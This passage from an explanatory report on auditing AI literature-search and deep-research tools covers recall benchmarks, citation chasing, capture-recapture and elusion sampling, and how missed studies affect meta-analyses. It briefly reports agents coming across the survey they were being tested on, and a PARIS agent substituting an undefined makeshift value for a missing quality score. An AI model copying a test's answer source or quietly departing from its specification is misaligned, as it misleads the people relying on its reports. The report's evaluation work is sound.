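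OpenAI's agent also limited its recall by stopping early. It listed 35 papers for surveys that contain 53 on average, so its recall could not have exceeded about two-thirds even if every listed paper had been correct. Short lists were only part of the problem, though. Qwen3.8-Max listed 171 papers, more than three times as many as it needed, and found about 13 of the 53, compared with about 11 for OpenAI's agent.

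The instructions changed between the original runs and the retest, so the comparison of 2025 with 2026 is imperfect. On 119 occasions in the original runs, the agents came across the survey they were being tested on. For the retest, Zhang and colleagues replaced the title with a neutral description of the topic and told the models not to copy existing surveys. This is a reasonable way to prevent cheating, but it makes the test less like ordinary use, where a researcher who asks for an overview of a field would want the tool to find the best existing survey and follow its references.

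### Ten thousand candidates for 37 references

Following references can raise recall a great deal if the candidate list may grow very long. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, built a search system and tested it on 250 computer science preprints from June 2025. For each preprint, the system tries to find the papers that the preprint cites:

1. A language model reads the preprint's full text and writes a varied set of search queries.
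2. The system sends these queries to three scholarly databases and collects the results.
3. It adds the papers that those results cite, then the papers that *those* cite, up to a fixed limit. (This is citation chasing, in the backward direction.)
4. It ranks all the candidates by how relevant they seem to the preprint.

Steps 1 and 2 alone never got recall much above 15%, however many results the system kept. Citation chasing pushed it past 80%. But a reader would have to go through about 10,000 ranked candidates to get there, as these figures for the best ranking method show:

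| Candidates kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | over 80% | about 0.3% |

Each preprint had about 37 references, so 80% recall means finding roughly 30 of them among 10,000 candidates, a precision of about 0.3%.

The system therefore finds most of the right papers but can't pick them out from the other candidates. A written review cites perhaps a few dozen works, and at that length recall in this test was still around 10 to 20%. With 100 candidates it was 22%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on TaxoBench with 94. The two tests differ in many ways, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to expect 80% recall from a tool that returns a short list.

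Sahu and colleagues also helped their system by giving it a finished paper, which already discusses the work it cites. A deep research tool usually gets only a sentence or two from someone asking for a new literature review.

### Missing topics

A report can cite few of the expected papers and still cover the subject if it draws the same information from other sources. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests coverage more directly by checking whether a report contains particular pieces of knowledge. A language model starts from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the temperance movement, and chooses links to follow, up to three steps away, to build a tree of connected topics. Each test case uses ten branches of the tree, and each link in those branches becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the report explains how the two linked topics are related.

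The benchmark has 144 cases with an average of 306 such questions. An agent sees only a general research request and never the questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then marks the agent's report. Breadth (*B*) measures how evenly the report covers the ten branches, while depth (*D*) gives extra weight to the chains of topics that the report follows furthest. The overall score for a case is their geometric mean:

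*S* = √(*B* × *D*)

A report with a breadth of 40% and a depth of 60% therefore scores about 49%. The formulas for breadth and depth also give partial credit for related topics, so a score of 49% does not mean that the report answered 49% of the questions.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents with 57.0%. Grok 4.5 followed with 51.0%, OpenAI's o3 deep research with 49.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 47.8%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, scored lowest with 32.0%. Subject mattered about as much as the choice of agent. Averaged over all agents, coverage was 53.7% for software development and 28.6% for industrial topics.

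These scores look better than TaxoBench's recall figures, but they measure something easier to obtain, because dozens of web pages may explain how two topics are related and a report can use any of them.

The questions come from Wikipedia, which probably affects the scores as well, because an agent that searches only Wikipedia has an advantage on them. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a setup where it could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia. The two setups also used different workflows, which may explain some of the difference.

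### Whose list is it?

All these scores rest on the assumption that the reference standard is correct. Sahu and colleagues tested that assumption for the reference lists of research papers. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each preprint in full, along with the title and abstract of every paper it cites, and grade each cited paper's relevance from 0 to 5. Only 51% of the human authors' citations scored 3 (at least moderately relevant) or higher. When the researchers cut their system's rankings to the same length as the human lists, 86% and 88% of the papers ranked by the two best methods scored that high.

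People's tendency to cite their collaborators can't explain the 35-point gap. Using a database of co-authorships, Sahu and colleagues found that 5.1% of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with about 2% for the best rankings, a difference of about three percentage points. Citations to collaborators were also no less relevant than the rest.

A better explanation is that authors cite papers for reasons other than a shared topic. A paper about medical chatbots may cite the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the software library its authors used. Both citations are proper, but a judge who sees only the abstracts will find neither relevant to medicine.

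The 86% and 88% are weak evidence that the machine's lists are better. The ranking methods and the judge both compare the preprint's text with a candidate's title and abstract, so they are likely to favour papers that resemble the preprint in the same way. Nobody has yet checked the judge's grades against human ones, as Sahu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, their finding means that a tool can lose points for leaving out a citation that no reader would miss.

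Off-topic citations probably explain only part of the low scores on TaxoBench. Even if only 51% of each survey's papers were on topic, and every one the agents found was among them, OpenAI's recall would rise from 20.92% to 41%, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 25.14% to 49%. Both would still have missed more than half of the on-topic papers. The true correction is probably smaller, because TaxoBench counts only papers that belong in one of a survey's topical categories, where a software library is unlikely to appear.

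Low recall against a survey is good evidence that a tool does not reproduce the survey, but weaker evidence of omission, because surveys rarely state their inclusion criteria. The physics comparison by Hell and colleagues has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues did not test how many of the papers in one expert's survey a second expert would find. They did ask two people to sort the same papers into categories for ten of the surveys, and agreement was only 23%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. If experts also differ this much in choosing papers, a second human survey might have recall far below 100% too.

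The same caution applies to precision, because a relevant paper that an agent retrieves still counts as an error if it is missing from the survey, whether through oversight or lack of space. Zhang and colleagues take the agents' low precision as a sign that most of what they retrieved was peripheral. Some of it surely was, but the low precision may also partly reflect gaps in the survey.

Systematic reviews make better reference standards because their criteria are explicit, but they also miss studies. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the human reviewers had missed, at least one in each review. Lau and Golder added these 11 to the list of eligible studies before calculating recall for both Elicit and the original reviews, so the original reviews score less than 100%.

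The longer list still lacks any study that both Elicit and the reviewers missed. Together they found 206 eligible studies. The reviewers found 195 of these (95%) and Elicit found 81 (39%). If both had missed another 20, the true figures would be 86% and 36%. The human score of 94.5% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

The Spanish plume corpus looks sounder. In the five scored searches, the tools named no articles beyond the 102 that Schultz and his co-authors had already found. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools mostly had access to openly available material, and the original search could also have missed an article that none of them could access.

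DRBench Pro scores depend heavily on which model wrote the questions. Huang and colleagues built the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8, so they used another model, Kimi K2.6, to rebuild the topic trees, research requests and questions for ten cases, and then retested four agents.

| Agent | Original questions | Kimi's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
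| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

Every score fell by 12 to 18 percentage points, and the four agents stayed in the same order. Ten cases are far from conclusive, but they suggest that such a benchmark is better for ranking tools than for measuring what share of a subject a report leaves out.

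## Can missing work be estimated without redoing the search?

The scores in the previous section all depended on a list of works that a tool should have found. A reader with a new review rarely has such a list, and compiling one could take as long as the 41 hours of screening for the physical activity review. Some quicker checks don't need one. A reader can look for papers they already know, follow the citations of the papers in the review, compare the results of two searches, or reread a random sample of the records that the search discarded.

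### Looking for known papers

Before opening the review, the checker lists some papers it should include, since reading it first would bring to mind the papers it cites. The checker then looks for the listed papers in the review's references. The test takes minutes, and any missing paper that meets the review's criteria is a definite omission.

A pass means much less, especially if the papers are famous. Suppose a thorough review finds 98% of all eligible papers. A poor review finds 95% of the famous ones, which make up a fifth of the total, but only 40% of the others, so its recall is 51%. With these invented figures, and treating each paper as a separate draw, the chances of passing a ten-paper test are:

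| Papers on the list | Thorough review passes | Poor review passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten famous papers | 82% | 60% |
| Ten drawn at random from all eligible papers | 82% | 0.1% |

The thorough review is only 1.4 times as likely as the poor one to pass the test when it uses famous papers, but about 700 times as likely when it uses randomly drawn papers. A checker can't draw papers at random without a complete list of the relevant ones, which doesn't exist, but can at least avoid the papers that everyone cites.

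Checking a list for famous papers can miss large gaps, as the Spanish plume search shows. Together, the five tools found the 1968 article that first described the plume's mechanism and the 1986 article that popularised its name. A checker who looked only for those two would have passed the combined list, even though it lacked 45 of the 102 articles.

Experts' suggestions can have the same weakness. *Modular literature review* describes a search method for health policy and reports that an international panel, asked whether the resulting reports had missed anything, suggested only studies that were already included. Another 29 searches then found four records that had probably been missed. One was missed because of a screening mistake, and another reported the relevant outcomes only in the full article.

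A checker can also take the list from earlier reviews, but the list will then miss whatever those reviews missed. *Comparison of a traditional systematic review approach with review-of-reviews and semi-automation* (Reddy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) collected the studies cited by 30 existing reviews of treatments for early prostate cancer. These included only 33 of the 59 studies eligible for the paper's own review update. Most of the missed studies were observational, and more than half dated from 2016 or later. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) checked its search against 83 eligible papers from two other surveys, so it presents the result as recall relative to those papers, not to the whole literature.

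The most informative papers for the list are those that a search is likely to miss. In *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning models, a carefully revised search of two databases returned 126,244 records but still missed about one in seven papers already known to be relevant. The missed papers tended to be ones that don't use the field's standard terms, or older design papers whose abstracts don't mention language models. A list of such papers would test the search much harder than a list of papers with the topic in their titles.

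A high average score doesn't guarantee that a particular review is complete either. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters for clinical trials against 1,456 trials from 105 published reviews. The best filter retrieved 98% of the trials but missed at least one trial in 19 of the reviews.

### Following the citations

Citation chasing can find studies that the checker has never heard of. It starts from the papers that the review includes:

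1. List every work that these papers cite (backward chasing).
2. Use a citation index to list every work that cites them (forward chasing).
3. Remove duplicates and anything the reviewers have already screened.
4. Screen the rest by the review's own criteria.
5. Repeat the process from any new eligible papers.

The method assumes that citations link the missing studies to the ones already found, which is often true. *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching* (Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit of one systematic review in which backward chasing identified 44% of the included studies, forward chasing 7%, and the initial keyword searches 25%. In *Citation tracking for systematic literature searching* (2023), an earlier review by the same team, databases supplied 26 of the 50 eligible reports, backward chasing 14, forward chasing 6, and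 experts and a web search the other four.

That earlier review examined 45 studies of the benefit of citation chasing, and 96% of them reported a benefit. A single extra reference could count as a benefit, so the high percentage doesn't mean the gains were large. The gains seem largest in fields with inconsistent vocabulary, such as public health, and smaller for well-defined medical treatments.

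Citations can lead to relevant papers that a keyword search misses because they use different words. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which built collections of AI papers, compared a collection expanded by following citations with one made by filtering an index for the keyword "code generation". The keyword collection held only a small fraction of the references in expert surveys of code generation, since much of the work that a field builds on doesn't use the field's name.

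Citation chasing fails when the missing studies have few links to the included ones. In the *LOCATE* evaluation, researchers set up monthly alerts for any paper citing one of 48 key articles on bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants. Over a year, the alerts produced 244 records, which took about five hours to screen. These records included one of the four new eligible trials that a full database search found.

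Reference lists can also miss a whole region's research. *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews* (Heinen, Goossen and Lunny, 2024) tested ways of finding 2,276 published reviews. The best pair of databases, combined with reference checking, missed 44 reviews, 34 of which were in journals from China.

In the ten-trial example, following reference lists from the four favourable trials would turn up the five missing ones only if somebody had cited them. A null trial newer than all five cited trials could not appear in their references. Hirt and colleagues therefore advise against relying on citation chasing alone for a review that aims to be complete. They suggest using reference lists to test a database search. If the lists contain eligible studies that the search missed, the search was probably too narrow. If they contain none, it might have been good enough.

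The work in backward chasing depends on the number of included papers. The computer science preprints that Sahu and colleagues tested had an average of 37 references each. If the 50 studies in the physical activity review had the same average, backward chasing would produce 1,850 titles, including duplicates. Screening them at 120 an hour would take about 15 hours.

### Estimating the total from the overlap of two searches

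Capture-recapture applies to two literature searches the same reasoning that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

Let *N* be the unknown number of eligible studies. The first search finds *n*₁ of them, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* studies turn up in both. The first search has found a share *n*₁/*N* of all the studies. If the two searches are independent, it should also have found about that share of the second search's studies, so

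*m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*

and therefore

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In Lau and Golder's breast reconstruction case, the human review found 41 eligible studies and Elicit found 16; 12 studies appeared in both. The formula estimates the total as 41 × 16 / 12, or about 55 studies. The two searches together found 45, so around ten would still be missing.

This simple formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, because the overlap is in the denominator. Had chance made the overlap 10 instead of 12, the estimate would have risen by 11, to 66. An overlap of 14 would have lowered it by only 8, to 47. With no overlap at all, the formula would require dividing by zero. Chapman's correction reduces the bias by adding one to each count:

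*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For breast reconstruction this is 42 × 17 / 13 − 1, or about 54. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, also give the variance:

Var(*N*) = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))

The variance is 35, so the standard error is 5.9 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42 to 66. Since 45 studies are already known, the data are compatible with zero to about 20 missing studies.

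The same calculation works for all four of Lau and Golder's reviews:

| Review | Human review | Elicit | Both | Known in total | Estimated total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 56 | 16 | 14 | 58 | 64 (54–73) |
| Physical activity | 50 | 13 | 12 | 51 | 54 (47–61) |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 54 (50–57) |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 16 | 12 | 45 | 54 (42–66) |

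Together the estimates imply about 19 eligible studies that neither search found. If so, the human reviewers' pooled recall was about 87%, not 95%.

Published estimates vary a lot in precision. Spoor and colleagues compared a MEDLINE search with a page-by-page search of the journal *Diabetic Medicine* and estimated a total of 160 trial reports (158 to 164), two of which neither search had found. These searches suited the method unusually well because they missed articles for different reasons. The person reading the journal overlooked some by mistake, while the MEDLINE search missed those with poor indexing or uninformative abstracts.

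*The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) estimated that there were 49 potentially relevant articles on computer tools for managing osteoporosis, of which 42 had been found. *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles available* (Lane, Dykeman and colleagues, 2013) estimated that there were 48 eligible studies of ward rounds in intensive care, of which 38 had been found. The interval around the second estimate ran from 39 to 131, so that search might have found nearly all the studies or less than a third of them.

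### When both searches have the same blind spot

The formula assumes that one search finding a study makes the other search neither more nor less likely to find it. Spoor and colleagues warn that if the two searches tend to find the same studies, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If the searches tend to find different studies, the estimate will be too high.

Suppose there are 100 eligible studies, and 50 of them are behind a paywall that neither search can get past. Each search finds 40 of the 50 open studies, and 32 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is correct for the open studies but leaves out the 50 behind the paywall.

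Something similar happened in Al Kalbani and colleagues' searches on the Spanish plume, where Codex found 42 of the 102 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 42 + 40 − 57 = 25 in common. Independent searches would have shared about 16. With an overlap of 25, the formula estimates a total of 67 articles, and any larger overlap gives a lower estimate. Even the upper end of the 95% interval, at most 77, is far below 102. The interval accounts for chance, but not for the two tools running on the same model and having trouble with the same publishers.

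The method works better when both searches have wide access. With the library login, Codex's 82 articles and Claude Code's 79 must have shared at least 59, so the estimate would have been between 82 and 110.

With three or more searches, statistical models can allow for some of the dependence between the searches. But *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013) shows how much one more source can change the estimate. In a search for articles on the quality of trauma care, MEDLINE and Embase together supplied 174 articles for full-text reading, and the model estimated that 186 existed (180 to 194). A third database then brought the number of known articles to 186, the full estimated total. The new estimate was 236 (211 to 284), and the two intervals did not overlap.

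### Sampling what the search threw away

An elusion sample is a random sample of discarded records, which a reviewer reads to estimate how many relevant ones the screening discarded. Because the sample is random, the reviewer needs no assumptions about which kinds of studies the screening missed.

The physical activity reviewers screened 4,868 records and included 50, which left 4,818. Suppose someone rereads 300 of these at random and finds nothing relevant. If *K* relevant records remain among the 4,818, the chance of this result is

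P(0) = C(4818 − *K*, 300) / C(4818, 300)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* records from *a*. (This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when nobody draws the same record twice.) For *K* = 46 the chance is 5.1%, and for *K* = 47 it is 4.8%. At 95% confidence, the clean sample therefore rules out 47 or more missed studies but not 46. With 46 missed, the review's recall would be 50/96, or 52%.

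Stronger guarantees need much larger samples:

| Recall to certify, at 95% confidence | Number of misses to rule out | Records to reread, none relevant | Hours at 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 or more | about 990 | 8 |
| 90% | 6 or more | about 1,890 | 16 |
| 95% | 3 or more | about 3,040 | 25 |
| 100% | 1 or more | about 4,580 | 38 |

Ruling out even one missed study requires rereading 95% of the discarded records, which is nearly as much work as screening everything again. The result would also have been considerably weaker if one of the 300 sampled records had been relevant, with a best estimate of 16 missed studies and an upper limit of 73.

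Even when elusion, the share of discarded records that are relevant, is low, a review can miss many studies. An elusion of 1% here would mean 48 missed studies, almost as many as the review included. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), lawyers who search for documents in court cases became oddly attached to samples of 2,399, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Here, two percentage points would be 96 of 4,818 records, nearly twice the number of included studies.

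These calculations assume that the person rereading the sample recognises every relevant record. If that person misses 13% of them, as single screeners did in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, the clean sample of 300 would be consistent with up to about 53 missed studies instead of 46.

*Recent AI-assisted reviews have used this method with very different sample sizes.* In *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI agents in software development, AI agents screened the papers and the researchers then checked some of the excluded ones. They found one that belonged in the review and extrapolated to about 7 misses among 669 exclusions, compared with 92 papers included. This implies a sample of roughly 95 papers, and finding one relevant paper in a sample of that size is compatible with as many as about 30 misses. Screening recall could then be as low as 75%, although the researchers give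 reasons to think there were fewer than 7 misses.

An elusion sample of the discarded records can't find a study that the search never retrieved, such as the one the physical activity review lost to its economic filter. The problem is worse for Elicit. In the breast reconstruction case, rereading every paper it rejected would have recovered 8 of the missing studies, but not the 21 that never reached its list of 500.

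A checker can partly avoid this problem by sampling from a wider pool. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate language models, built its corpus by keyword search. To estimate what the keywords missed, the researchers had an AI system screen a random sample of 9,815 from the 132,899 other records that a scholarly index had filed under the same broad topics. They estimated that this pool contained 4,761 more eligible papers (4,286 to 5,287), so the corpus had captured about 60% of the eligible papers on those topics. The estimate includes papers that the original search never returned, but excludes any that the index lacks or filed under other topics. The interval reflects sampling error, and the AI screener's mistakes could add further error.

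### When can a screener stop?

Many reviewers screen with software that learns from their decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. Researchers call this technology-assisted review. It saves time only if the reviewers stop before the end of the queue, so they need a rule for when to stop.

Yang and colleagues describe several rules of thumb. Reviewers may stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when recent batches contain few relevant records. Neither rule says what recall the reviewers have reached. The deep research agent that stops when its plan looks complete has the same weakness. (Stopping because further studies could no longer change the conclusion is a separate idea.)

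*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proposes a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. Before the main screening starts, separate reviewers read randomly chosen records until they have found a set number of relevant ones. The main reviewers then work through the queue without knowing which records these are, and stop once they have rediscovered enough of them.

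To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, 14 hidden records are enough if the reviewers find all 14. If they had found less than 80% of the relevant records, the chance that all 14 were among them would be below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 hidden records the limit would be 5.5%, which is just too high. Larger samples leave room for some misses:

| Hidden relevant records | Number to rediscover before stopping |
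|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |

The smallest sample can require more reviewing than a larger one, because the last hidden record may be an unusual one near the end of the queue. Lewis and colleagues simulated the rule on a collection of news stories. For one topic, the worst of 100 runs with 14 hidden records went through 759 of the 805 batches before stopping. For another, the worst run with 14 hidden records required 14 times as much reviewing as the worst run with 30.

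A common shortcut is to calculate recall on the sample after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues prove that this stops too early on average, because each new calculation is another chance for the sample to reach the target by luck. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of 10 relevant documents, average recall at the stopping point is about 45%.

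Repeated elusion samples have the same problem. Some teams draw a sample, resume screening if it contains anything relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. If each sample had a 5% chance of wrongly passing a poor review, and the review barely improved between attempts, it would have a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

The main burden of a certified rule is finding the hidden records. In a collection like the physical activity review's, where about 1% of records are relevant, finding 14 relevant records would mean reading roughly 1,400 chosen at random. According to Yang and colleagues, estimating recall to within five percentage points would take about 385 relevant records, which at that rate would mean reading about 38,500. The rule also needs a fixed collection to sample from, which a tool searching the live web doesn't have.

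### What each check costs and what a pass means

The table compares the four checks for a review the size of the physical activity one, using the rough figures above.

| Check | Work | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Known papers | Minutes, for someone who knows the field | The review has those papers. It says little about the rest if they are famous. |
| Citation chasing | About 15 hours for backward chasing | No eligible study appears in the included papers' reference lists. |
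| Capture-recapture | A second search, plus checking its new finds | Few studies are missing among those that both searches could reach, if the searches were independent. |
| Elusion sample | 2.5 hours for 300 records, 25 hours for 3,040 | The number of relevant records among the discards is probably below a stated limit. |

Capture-recapture needs a second search, which could take as long as the first if done conventionally. An AI tool can reduce that work. For the physical activity question, Elicit accepted 30 papers, 12 of which the human review already included, leaving only 18 to check. For a reader who has only the finished report, a different AI tool is probably the most practical way to look for unfamiliar papers, even if the two tools are too similar for the estimate to be reliable.

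An elusion sample, a random sample of the records the tool discarded, gives the most reliable estimate of missing work. A reader can draw one only if the tool provides those records, since a reference list doesn't include them.

### What a search log shows

A search log can't show how many studies are missing, but it can show where to look for them.

Some of the errors recorded in a log would be very hard to spot in a finished review. *PARIS* (2026), which introduces a team of AI agents for writing systematic reviews, describes one run that ended with 123 papers. The agents lost two papers they had already accepted and added a duplicate. They retrieved the full text of only 29 of the 123, all from arXiv. The OpenAlex index was unreachable during a quality check, so one agent replaced the missing score with a makeshift value that the system's specification doesn't define.

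Logs also show whether the tool never retrieved a missing study or retrieved it and then dropped it. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether search agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. In about half of the cases, none of the agent's searches returned the target paper. About two-thirds of the target papers that agents did find came from their first query. The agents also found many target papers but ranked them too low.

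If the log shows that the tool skipped a database, earlier research can give a rough idea of how many references it missed. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together retrieved 96% of the references across a set of reviews. But they missed more than 5% of the references in a third of the reviews.

A log of queries still leaves some decisions unexplained. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a search in which the user wrote the prompt and received hundreds of references, but had little insight into how the model had selected or rated them. Readers also need a list of accepted papers, not just a count, because they can't check papers that a tool doesn't name, such as the 19 that Gemini left out of its Spanish plume report. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend requiring every tool to provide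 a complete, auditable list of articles.

They also advise users to find out where and why a tool was blocked, and whether any publisher's journals are missing from the results. Before the library login, Claude Code had found nothing from five of the seven publisher groups in the corpus. One of the five was the American Meteorological Society, whose website had blocked the tool. A person who saw this in the log could have searched the free articles there by hand.

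## When does a missed study change the conclusion?

One large trial that disagrees with the included studies could overturn a review's conclusion, while ten small trials that agree with them would change almost nothing. A checker therefore can't tell whether the conclusion is wrong from an estimate of how many studies are missing. It may be more useful to check whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion than whether the list of studies is complete.

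Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* that people often confuse an exhaustive search with an unbiased one. A search that finds only half of the studies can be just as unbiased as a complete one if the half it finds is essentially random. A review that aims to estimate how well a treatment or test works may need only a large enough unbiased sample.

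Recall is a poor guide here because it counts every study equally. Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, give an example with five hypothetical trials. The result is a risk ratio, which is the risk of some event in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. All five trials together give a ratio of 2.65. A search that found only one of them would have a recall of 20%, whichever one it was:

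| Only trial found | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| A | 2.63 |
| B | 27.00 |
| E | 0.52 |

Trial A carries 63% of the weight in the full analysis, so omitting the other four trials hardly changes the estimate. If a review included only Trial E, the estimate would fall on the other side of 1, but its 95% interval (0.03 to 8.53) is too wide to conclude much from.

Kusa and colleagues also removed publications at random from real Cochrane reviews. Removing one from each review (average recall 92%) left 95% of the numerical results unchanged, and removing five (average recall 63%) left 76% unchanged. Some of this stability is expected because a review reports many results and each publication has data on only some of them.

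### 2,512 meta-analyses with studies removed

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. Many medical meta-analyses report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 20 of 100 treated patients relapse (odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25) and 50 of 100 untreated patients do (odds of 50 to 50, or 1), the odds ratio is 0.25.

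The largest test of search shortcuts comes from Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. They took the main meta-analysis from each of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, removed the studies that a shortcut would have lost, and recalculated the odds ratio. These are six of the ten shortcuts they tried:

| Shortcut | Studies kept | Odds ratio changed by 5% or more, or no usable data left | No usable data left |
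|---|---|---|---|
| Search PubMed only | 89% | 19% | 4% |
| Last 20 years only | 77% | 29% | 11% |
| Trials with at least 50 people | 77% | 32% | 10% |
| Last ten years only | 46% | 61% | 30% |
| Last five years only | 25% | 81% | 49% |
| Largest trial only | 16% | 66% | 2% |

A 5% change is often harmless, since it would move an odds ratio from 0.80 to 0.84. When only PubMed was searched, about 10% of the meta-analyses either lost all their data or had results that changed by 20% or more. Marshall and colleagues compare this with a survey in which guideline developers and policy makers said they would accept a wrong answer from about one rapid review in ten.

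Only five of about 25,000 recalculations using the ten shortcuts changed a significant effect in one direction to a significant effect in the other. Far more often, a significant result stopped being significant because too few patients remained. This happened in 2% to 14% of meta-analyses, depending on the shortcut. Another 0.6% to 3% became significant when the full analysis was not.

The meta-analyses were fragile partly because they were small, with a median of four studies each. Norman and colleagues cite a test by Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues in which narrower searches changed the conclusions of 36% of randomly chosen reviews, but only 11% of those with at least ten studies. The most common change was a loss of confidence.

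The PubMed figures are probably optimistic because Marshall and colleagues assumed that a search of PubMed would find every study indexed there. They also cite a reanalysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, contained 92% of the relevant articles, but the reviews' own searches retrieved only 73%. AI tools can miss much more. Elicit's average recall in Lau and Golder's test was 39.5%, which is closer to the ten-year cutoff in the table than to the PubMed search.

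### When the misses lean one way

A shortcut that changes many results could still be unbiased if it shifts them equally in both directions. Marshall and colleagues tested this on the meta-analyses that compared a treatment with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The average shift ranged from 1.6% in the treatment's favour (searching PubMed only) to 4.5% against it (including only the last 15 years), and for eight of the ten shortcuts it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual results shifted much more, but about as often in one direction as the other. The studies that the shortcuts missed tended to have weaker methods than those that remained, so some of the changed results may have been closer to the truth.

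Marshall and colleagues warn that an average of zero could hide opposite biases in different medical specialties. AI tools are a further reason for doubt, because whether they miss a study depends on its accessibility, age and popularity. In the Spanish plume searches, some tools' results omitted whole publishers, and Claude Code found recent articles far more reliably than old ones. Other agents favored evidence repeated on many web pages.

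Of these three, age is the least worrying, at least in medicine, because the date cutoffs produced little bias. None of the ten shortcuts resembles a preference for popular studies. If trials with striking results attract more citations and web pages, a tool that favors popular studies will tend to find those trials and miss the ones with null results.

Limited access to journals could also change a review's conclusion. Norman and colleagues report that Sampson and colleagues found consistently smaller effects in studies indexed in Embase but not in PubMed. Sampson and colleagues reasoned that such studies were too rare to shift a typical meta-analysis. That reasoning may not hold for a tool that cannot open half of the journals in a field.

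Some evidence suggests that AI errors can be harmless. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, the papers that language models wrongly rejected did not substantially affect the conclusions. But that test compared screening methods, and a tool that also runs its own searches has more opportunities to bias the review in one direction.

### Nine rapid reviews

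A missed study can change a review's statistics without changing what an expert would conclude. Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, examined this using three Cochrane reviews. For each review, three people each did a quick version. They shared a simple PubMed search, extended with articles that PubMed listed as similar to a few known studies. Working alone, each person then screened the results and checked reference lists. Affengruber and colleagues recalculated the main results from the studies each person had found, and asked the Cochrane authors whether they would still draw the same conclusion.

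| Question | Abstracts screened (quick version / Cochrane) | Studies found | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the drug nivolumab help adults with Hodgkin's lymphoma? | about 100 / 675 | 3 of 3, all three times | Same conclusion |
| Should hormone treatment for advanced prostate cancer start early or late? | about 200 / 19,380 | 4, 5 and 6 of 10 | Same conclusion, with less certainty |
| Do unconditional cash transfers improve health in poorer countries? | about 400 / 30,453 | 8, 9 and 10 of 21 | Same conclusion with less certainty (one review); no conclusion possible (two reviews) |

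Seven of the nine quick reviews led to the Cochrane conclusion, even though some missed more than half of the studies. The other two, both on cash transfers, had too little evidence to support any conclusion.

The cash transfer reviews did badly mainly because of where the studies were published. The PubMed search found only 7 of the 21, and the other 14 were outside academic journals or in journals that PubMed doesn't index. For prostate cancer, the search found nine of the ten trials, but the people screening alone then rejected three to five of them.

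Readers of an inconclusive review at least know to look further, but they may not realize they need to when an AI tool has written something under every heading.

The sample is small, and Affengruber and colleagues chose the three topics for convenience. The Cochrane authors supplied the known studies that started each search, including two of the three on lymphoma. They already knew what their full reviews had found, which may have made them more willing to say that nothing had changed.

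### Stopping when the evidence is enough to decide

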